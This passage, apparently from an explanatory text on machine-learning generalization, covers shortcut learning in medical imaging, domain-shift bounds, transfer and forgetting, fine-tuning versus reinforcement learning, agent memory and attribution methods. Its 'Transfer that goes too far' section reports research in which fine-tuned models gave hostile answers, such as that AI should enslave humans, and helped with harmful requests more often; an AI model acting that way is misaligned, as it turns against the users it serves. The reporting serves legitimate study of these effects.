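Early COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger shortcut. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They assembled a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain,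 which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Their models had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 or 0.70 on the other dataset, depending on which one was used for training.

Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the models highlighted the markers that label a patient's left or right side. In a test of their influence, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

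Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut if both hospitals share it. For example, patients' positions in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and the models used this cue. Some of the performance that remained on the new data may therefore have been unrelated to the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease, although they didn't measure that share directly.

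### What theory can guarantee

Ideally, a developer could calculate how far accuracy might fall before using a model somewhere new. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound for classifiers with two possible answers. The source is where the training data come from, the target is where the model will be used, and H is the class of rules that training chooses from. For every rule in H:

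target error ≤ source error + ½·d_HΔH(source, target) + λ

- **Source error** is how often the rule is wrong on source data. An ordinary held-out test estimates it.
- **d_HΔH**, the divergence, measures how different the two kinds of data look to the rules in H. For each pair of rules, compare how often they disagree on the source and on the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference for any pair, and estimating it doesn't require knowing the right answers.
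- **λ** is the source error plus the target error of the one rule in H for which this sum is smallest. If no rule works well in both places, λ is large, and training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good rule for the target.

Suppose H contains only the two rules from the cow example, and in the target set, half the photos of each animal are taken on grass. The rules disagree on 14% of the source photos and 50% of the target photos, so half the divergence is the difference, 0.36. The shape rule has the smaller combined error, 0.10 + 0.10, so λ is 0.20.

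| Rule | Source error | ½·d_HΔH | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Go by shape | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The bound holds for both rules but doesn't help in choosing between them. It allows more errors than flipping a coin would produce, and it is higher for the better rule, because the only term that differs between the rules is source error, which is lower for the shortcut.

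The bound is usually even looser for a large network, because a larger H is more likely to contain two rules that disagree far more often on one dataset than on the other. For example, Zech's hospital-recognizing network can be treated as a rule that answers "yes" for NIH images. It disagrees with a rule that always answers "no" on almost all NIH images and almost no Mount Sinai images. If H contains both rules, half the divergence is at least 0.999, so the bound is consistent with a model trained at one hospital being wrong on practically every patient at the other.

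Two of the terms are also hard to obtain. Computing the divergence exactly is intractable for most useful classes of rules, though it can be approximated. Estimating λ requires correct answers for the target data, which the developer usually doesn't have. The bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the error on the target.

### How much accuracy falls in practice

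With no usable forecast, researchers have to measure the drop. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with changes that occur in real use, and trained standard models of the time on them. Four of the results are:

| Task | What changes | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
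| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | From the average comment to the worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing Python code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A lower score in a new place could mean that the task is harder there. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to count where they grow close together. Where possible, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model partly on data from the new setting and tested both models there. The satellite figures come from such a comparison, so greater difficulty can't explain the gap. The tumor figures don't have this control.

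The ten datasets are also a biased sample, because Koh and colleagues selected them for their large drops in accuracy. They left out realistic changes that reduced accuracy only slightly, such as moving from one product category to another in customer reviews, or from one location to another in street scenes. WILDS shows that large drops happen in ordinary applications, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

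### Equal scores, different behavior

In the cow example, the shortcut scored higher than shape on the held-out test. If shape had also been right 95% of the time, the two rules would have scored the same, and something as arbitrary as the starting weights could have determined which one the network learned. One training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The counting and comparing networks for exclusive-or are a small example.

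The toxic-comment results in WILDS show a similar pattern. Across repeated training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 percentage points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst group. Some of the difference arises because scores on a small group are noisier. Still, a developer who picked a run by its average accuracy would be choosing almost at random with respect to accuracy on the worst group.

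### More varied data

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the shortcut fails more often. If the developer in the cow example added photos until only 80% of the cows stood on grass and 80% of the camels on sand, shape would become the more accurate rule, even without perfectly balanced backgrounds.

Adding data sources doesn't always reduce shortcuts. In Zech's study, combining data from two hospitals created a shortcut because their pneumonia rates differed. The gap between internal and external scores almost vanished when the rates were equal. New data help when they weaken the link between the shortcut cue and the answer, rather than just adding images with the same link. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise recommends less biased and more accurately labeled data over larger quantities.

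Developers can check for some shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect specific shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray datasets. Sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these checks may still contain shortcuts that nobody looked for.

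Data augmentation changes the training images at random. Turning some gray or shifting their colors, for example, makes color a less reliable cue. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes data augmentation as a way of removing features. It works only if the developer happens to remove the right ones. Randomly changing colors would weaken the link between green and cows, but it wouldn't remove a metal token from the corner of an X-ray.

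### Training for invariance

Other methods are meant to find the shortcut automatically by comparing several sources of training data. Suppose the background is 95% reliable at one farm and 80% reliable at another, while shape is 90% reliable at both. Shape is then probably the better feature to use at a third farm, because its reliability didn't change between the first two. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) applies this idea by penalizing features whose best use differs between sources. A related method, CORAL, penalizes differences between sources in the averages and correlations of a network's activations.

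Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight such methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images, training 45,900 networks. They gave every method the same data augmentation and equally thorough tuning. When they chose each method's settings using only held-out data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on new sources. CORAL, the best of the special methods, averaged 67.2%, and IRM averaged 66.0%.

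WILDS gave similar results. On tumor slides, CORAL reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. The main exception was toxic comments, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group during training raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The method had an advantage because that group was already in the training data, so it only had to give the group more weight.

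One of the seven collections suggests why invariant training is hard to use. It consists of handwritten digits whose colors predict the label to a different degree in each source. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used labeled data from the new source instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could produce a better rule, but the researchers couldn't identify it without data from the new source. A developer who had such data could also add them to the training set.

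Making a model invariant to the source of its data can't help when every positive example comes from one source and every negative example from another, as in many of the COVID-19 datasets. Removing all information about the source would then remove all information about the diagnosis too.

### Training on captioned images

The largest gains have come from much broader training data. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and a standard classifier both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a common set of test photos, though only the standard classifier had trained on ImageNet's labels. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard classifier 25.2%.

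This is useful for anyone who wants to classify sketches, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP had learned a more general rule, because CLIP had probably trained on many sketches from the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this explanation by training CLIP models on web images filtered to exclude the styles in the test. It found that a significant part of CLIP's performance depended on training images in the same style as the test. So pretraining on this scale seems to work partly because the training data already include examples similar to those the model meets later. That helps less with a hospital's private scans, which aren't on the web.

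### How large the drops are in medical imaging now

Recent studies of medical imaging mostly report smaller losses than those of the COVID-19 detectors. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) trained chest X-ray models on images from one Boston hospital and tested them on two other American datasets. AUC, averaged over seven findings, fell by 0.009 to 0.027, while the AUC of Zech's single-hospital models fell by 0.025 to 0.085. The comparison is rough, partly because the same software labeled the Boston X-rays and one of the two test datasets, which makes the newer test easier.

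*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies from 2022 to 2025. At new sites, the AUC of a commercial prostate cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and the AUC of a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from flu on CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90. A detector of multiple sclerosis lesions scored 0.933 at new sites with synthetic images added to its training data and 0.836 without them. Six published studies are too few to establish a typical drop.

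Medical foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks, still pick up a lot of information about where an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 small tissue images from five medical centers. A simple classifier using the activations of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

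de Jong and colleagues also counted each image's 50 nearest neighbors, meaning the images with the most similar activations. They divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. The ratio exceeded 1 for only one model, Virchow2, at 1.2.

A model can represent the center without using it for a diagnosis, so these figures don't directly measure lost accuracy. But the center did contribute to errors. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2's nearest neighbors got the cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbors came from the same center as the image, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

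Published results probably understate how much accuracy falls at smaller or poorer hospitals. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* points out that developers train and test medical foundation models mostly on curated data from large academic centers, many of them in rich countries.

Accuracy can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on a second set of patients from the institution that had supplied its training data. Data collection for the second set ended eleven months later than for the first. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so a hospital that tests a model on its own patients before adopting it would still need to repeat the test periodically.

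## Whether learning one task helps with another

A chest X-ray model at a new hospital performs the same task on different images. In other cases the task itself changes, as when a developer adapts a classifier of everyday photos to identify mushrooms, or trains a language model on mathematics hoping it will also get better at writing code. Whether the earlier training helps depends on what the model learned from it.

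### Measuring transfer

The transfer gain compares two models trained on the same data for a new task, called the target. Only one of them has also trained on another task, the source.

transfer gain = target score with source training − target score without it

For example, a developer might have 500 labeled photos of mushrooms. A network trained only on these might identify 60% of new mushroom photos correctly, while a network trained first on a million everyday photos and then on the same 500 might identify 85%. The transfer gain would be 25 percentage points.

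The gain can also be negative. For example, a network might learn to treat every photo and its mirror image as the same, so that its layers compute identical activations for both. This does no harm when the task is to recognize cats, but left and right gloves are mirror images of each other. If the developer freezes those layers, so their weights no longer change, and trains only a new last layer to tell left gloves from right, the network can only guess and scores 50%. If a network trained on the gloves alone scores 90%, the transfer gain is −40 points.

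### Which layers transfer

The usual way to get a positive gain is to pretrain a network and then fine-tune it. A developer trains the network on a large, general dataset, copies its weights, and continues training on the target data, often with a new last layer. Freezing the copied layers is safer when there are few target examples, because a large network can easily overfit them.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how well each layer transfers. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 photo categories in half and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, filled the remaining layers with random weights, and trained the new network on the other half.

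The first two layers transferred almost perfectly when copied and frozen. These layers mostly detect edges and patches of color, which are useful for any photo. Accuracy fell when the researchers also copied and froze later layers, partly because the last layers were too specialized in their original categories. It also fell because neurons in the middle layers had adapted to those in neighboring layers during training, and new upper layers couldn't relearn that coordination. This second problem appeared even when the copied layers came from a network trained on the same categories.

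Letting the copied layers change turned the loss into a gain. Networks trained on one half alone got 62.5% right, and fine-tuned networks averaged 1.6 points more, even though the target half had about 645,000 photos to train on. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because networks copied from the same half and trained for just as long improved far less. Transfer was worse when one half contained only man-made objects and the other only natural ones.

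Pretraining helps language models so much that developers don't train chatbots on the target data alone. Studies of further training therefore usually compare a model's performance before and after that training.

### Forgetting

Learning a new task can also make a model worse at an old one. For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. Its first task has one example, where the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and the model solves it with both weights at 1. In the second task, the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Training on the second task alone raises w1 to 3 but leaves w2 at 1, because x2 is 0 and so w2 doesn't affect the output. The model now outputs 4 on the first task instead of 2.

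Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but the loss on the second task doesn't depend on w2, so gradient descent never changes it. A remedy called replay mixes examples from the first task into the new training, so the loss includes both tasks and training reaches 3 and −1.

Large losses of this kind are called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), from the CLE Team, traces the discovery to 1989. *When Domains Interact* (2026) measures forgetting as accuracy on the first task after both stages of training, minus accuracy on that task right after the first stage.

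### Breakout with a raised paddle

Game-playing agents of the 2010s often transferred very little of what they learned. Most used reinforcement learning (RL), or trial and error with a numerical reward. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a leading RL method of the time, on the standard version of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They then tested A3C on altered versions of the game without further training and compared it with their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses them to plan.

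| Change to the game | A3C | A3C with object information | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A rule such as "keep the paddle under the ball" would have worked at either height, so A3C must have learned something narrower. Kansky and colleagues didn't report its score on the standard game, so we don't know how far its score fell. A3C also trained on only 200,000 frames, while agents of that period often trained on tens of millions. Schema Networks trained on half as many frames, on a smaller version of the game, but their design already assumed that the world is made of objects that affect their neighbors.

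Later agents did much better after training on more varied games. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents overfitted to small sets of levels, and needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to play new ones as well as familiar ones. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on about 700,000 generated games and could then play some they had never practiced, including hide-and-seek. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, at least with a harness that preserved its reasoning. The Breakout result still shows the risk of training on a single game, but it no longer describes what neural networks can do in general.

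### Copying answers or finding them

Much of a language model's later training is either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers token by token. In RL, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta. One task was a card game in which the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was following directions through city streets, with answers such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the rule in force. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned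 model and used equal computing power.

| Test with the changed rule | Before | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation steps, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation steps, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL's gains in the card game are small, but the fine-tuned models' scores fall sharply. A score of 1.3% is about what one would expect from a model that kept answering "north" when it was told to use "left" or "right".

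Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blames the training prompts. If every training example states the same rule, a model can take the shortcut of ignoring the statement and still get every answer right. When Lin varied the instructions and added written reasoning to the worked answers, fine-tuning matched or beat RL on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The rule was just as fixed in Chu's RL runs, so RL does seem less prone to this shortcut, but better data can keep fine-tuned models from taking it too.

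Developers can use both fine-tuning and RL. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning in the card game, every RL run failed because the untuned model produced rambling text instead of answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which plain fine-tuning followed by RL did best once researchers had fixed bugs in the training software.

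### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

The same dispute arises over the more practical question of whether training on mathematics improves a model in other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base only on math problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for correct answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same base model and training problems from Huan's collection.

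| Test (scores in %) | Huan: before | Fine-tuned | RL | Cheng: before | Fine-tuned | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
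| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

In Huan's experiment, the transfer gain on following instructions was −26.9 points for fine-tuning and +0.8 for RL. Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning hurt performance, but their RL model lost 6.6 points too. The effect of RL also depends on the base model. The same RL training on math lowered Qwen's score on a tool-use test from 30.9% to 22.7% but raised the score of Google's Gemma-3-12B from 43.3% to 52.6%.

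Some of the forgetting may be less serious than it looks. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. A score of zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped answering in the expected form. That would be a fault in a product, but the model may still have the knowledge.

Two other studies from 2026 found that models had been fine-tuned too briefly or on too little data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on about 20,000 math solutions that included long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, transfer was weak, as in earlier work. Scores in other subjects often dipped at first and then recovered. After eight passes, coding had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Weaker models gained little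 from the same data and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL with ordinary fine-tuning on different amounts of data. In their RL runs, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight attempts at each math problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution per problem. RL raised the model's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning did worse. Fine-tuning on as many solutions as RL had used, about 138,000, did as well as RL. Most of those solutions had wrong final answers, but including them still helped, perhaps because many of their steps were right. The best mixture of solutions beat RL, but 90% of them came from the RL-trained model, so fine-tuning did better partly by copying what RL had found.

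The slogan in Chu's title is therefore too strong. RL transfers better under many common conditions, but long training and plentiful, varied data can close the gap. These experiments mostly used open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. It is harder to know whether the best commercial models behave the same way.

### What carries over

Mathematical knowledge is probably not the main thing that transfers from mathematics to coding. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. The model's coding score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game teaches neither subject, but the solutions contained a lot of checking and backtracking, which are useful in both coding and science.

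Reinforcement learning (RL) may mostly make a model use abilities it already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as RL on math problems did. *When Domains Interact* reports that mathematics improved after RL on any of four subjects, while logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles.

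Cheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this uneven pattern. They treat answering as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and argue that RL shifts a model toward strategies that earned rewards in training. This helps with a new task if the same strategies work there, and hurts if the task needs one that training made rare. Fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in the worked answers, so its effect on other tasks depends more on who wrote those answers. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers. Those strategies may be new, or the original model may have used them too rarely to show up.

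### Learning from the prompt

A model can also learn from text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through finetuning. To rule out prior knowledge, they used invented people and nonsense words. In one example, all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so the model should infer that all troff are yomp.

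When the model had to reverse facts about fictional celebrities, it was nearly perfect if it learned them from the prompt and scored near zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Learning from the prompt also worked much better for the nonsense inferences. Its advantage was smaller when the facts belonged to a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, disguised with nonsense words. Fine-tuned models got some of those reversals right, possibly because related facts let them reach the answer another way. Both methods struggled with a category when the model had learned only one fact about it.

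Researchers had a model draw inferences from training data in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data often did better than one that learned from the prompt. The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may be different in current models.

### Transfer that goes too far

The card-game models learned too narrow a rule, but a model can also learn one that is too broad. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had undisclosed security holes (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set chosen in advance, while the original GPT-4o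 almost never did.

Fine-tuning on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This control experiment suggests that the original model had learned to act against the user, not just to write insecure code. Both rules fit the original examples, but only the rule of acting against the user also covers unrelated questions. In the control, the user wants the insecure code, so the examples no longer support that rule.

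Later work partly supports this reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that such fine-tuning strengthens an internal feature connected with villainous characters, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples can restore normal behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning can be used to predict how badly it will answer them afterward. The paper also tested other training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that fit the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. These results suggest that training reaches the broad rule easily because the rule builds on something the model already represents.

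The effect appears in many model families and sizes, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), but its cause is still disputed. The exact rates may also be unreliable. The paper cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test can count a general loss of ability as misalignment. Its own benchmark pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one to separate the two.

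Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics, the models helped with harmful requests more often, and their written reasoning sometimes included the justification that the purpose was educational. The increase was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning.

### What agents retain between tasks

People who start a new job get better at it over months. An AI agent could do so in two ways. Its developer could keep training it, which changes its weights permanently but may make it forget what it learned earlier. Or the agent could write notes and read them later, which doesn't change its weights.

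Changing the weights already works for some narrow models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch, which introduced 25 product configurations over five years. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining each time would often be infeasible. Methods designed to limit forgetting predicted better than plain fine-tuning and other alternatives, and reduced cost-related measures by more than 40%.

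Tests of language-model agents mostly concern notes and other records. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of related problems, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. They ran each agent once with access to its earlier experience and once without, and expressed the difference in score as a share of the possible improvement. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

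The best result in June 2026 was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation history in the prompt. The same model scored 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. A more elaborate memory system cost the most and scored 8.6%. Agents also tended to stick to early mistakes about the database even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models in October on 120 series of five professional assignments each. Agents had to pass each assignment to reach the next. Their weights were fixed, but they could carry files, notes and skills from one assignment to the next. With one chance to revise failed work after feedback, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series. These scores measure how much work the agents completed more than how much they learned, because a capable agent could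 pass many assignments without remembering anything from earlier ones. The earlier test isolates learning better, but its models are now several generations old.

Notes have an advantage over weights because people can read, correct and delete them, but notes can still cause negative transfer. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a rule for repairing one kind of bug and saves it in a shared memory. The rule may then enter the prompt when the agent is repairing a different kind of bug, so the agent has to decide where each lesson applies as well as what to remember.

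## Explaining one decision by scoring its inputs

Tests can expose a shortcut only on inputs that someone thought to try. Attribution methods instead explain a single decision by scoring how much each part of the input, such as an entry on a loan form, a word or a pixel, contributed to the output. Unlike attribution graphs, they don't try to describe the steps between input and output.

A simple loan rule can illustrate how the main methods work. A bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a good income and a good credit history. Each input is 1 if good and 0 if bad, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Ana has both, so she gets the loan. How much did each input contribute to that decision?

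### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighborhood of one input:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give copies more weight the closer they are to the original.
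4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, and use its coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is a copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features.

Ana's application has only four possible versions. If they all count equally, the best fit is −0.25 + 0.5·income + 0.5·history, so each feature scores 0.5. If each change to the application divides a version's weight by four, both scores rise to 0.8. Both answers are correct for the neighborhood they describe, but the person running LIME has to choose the neighborhood. With more features, LIME also has to pick versions at random, so two runs can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook these sources of uncertainty.

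### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff among people who earned it together. The same method can score a model's input features. It starts from a baseline input and switches the features, one at a time, to their values in the input being explained. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is switched, averaged over every possible order.

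Take a baseline applicant with a bad income and a bad history. If Ana's income goes in first, the output stays at 0, and then her history raises it to 1. In the other order, her income gets the credit. Each feature therefore scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The general formula for feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

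SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, usually fills in the missing features with values from a sample of other people and averages the model's outputs. Calculating exact scores for 20 features requires about a million sets of features, so the software often estimates the scores from a sample of those sets.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. The last row of the table assumes a population in which 80% have a good income, 50% have a good history, and the two are independent.

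| Baseline for Ana | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad income, bad history | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Good income, bad history | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Average over the population | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The total is always Ana's output minus the baseline output. Income scores low in the last row because most people in the population have a good income.

Ben has a good income but a bad credit history, and the bank rejects him. With the first baseline, both of his scores are zero, even though a good credit history would have got him the loan. The scores are zero because the output is 0 for Ben, for the baseline and for every mixture of the two.

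### Integrated gradients

A network's gradient shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. It can miss important inputs, because an output that has already reached its maximum no longer responds to them. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method from Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the input x:

score of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ at b + α(x − b) dα

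The bank's rule jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, so let the output be income × history, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope with respect to income equals the current value of history, which averages 0.5. Each feature again scores 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), income scores 0 because it doesn't change along the path.

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. A black pixel then scores zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the model recognized.

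### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes heatmaps for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a grid of activations for each of its detectors. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each detector, which is the average gradient of the class score over the detector's grid. It then computes the heat in each cell:

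heat = ReLU(w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + …)

where w is a detector's weight and A its activation in that cell. Say an ear detector has a weight of 0.5 for "horse" and a grass detector has −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets a heat of 1.8. A cell with 0 and 5 would get −1, which ReLU turns into 0. In many networks the grid is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a typical input, and the heatmap looks like a soft blob.

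### The tag on the horse photos

Heatmaps have exposed shortcuts that nobody was looking for. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions, describes the best-known case. A classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photos, recognized horses well, but its heatmaps were brightest on a photographer's source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photos. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer found the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse.

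*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organizers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge missed the watermarks for many years. The held-out photos had the same watermarks. The original classifier was an older type of model, not a deep network, but *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) found a neural network that also relied on the watermark, along with the rider.

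LIME has had similar successes with text. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. Explanations showed that it depended on a quirk of the dataset and would fail on other documents. In Ribeiro's version of this experiment, words from the message headers, such as "Posting", indicated which topic a post was about.

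The horse result is convincing mainly because editing the photos confirmed the cause that the heatmap had suggested. DeGrave and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. These tests are needed because a heatmap alone provides only a hypothesis about the model.

### Heatmaps of an untrained network

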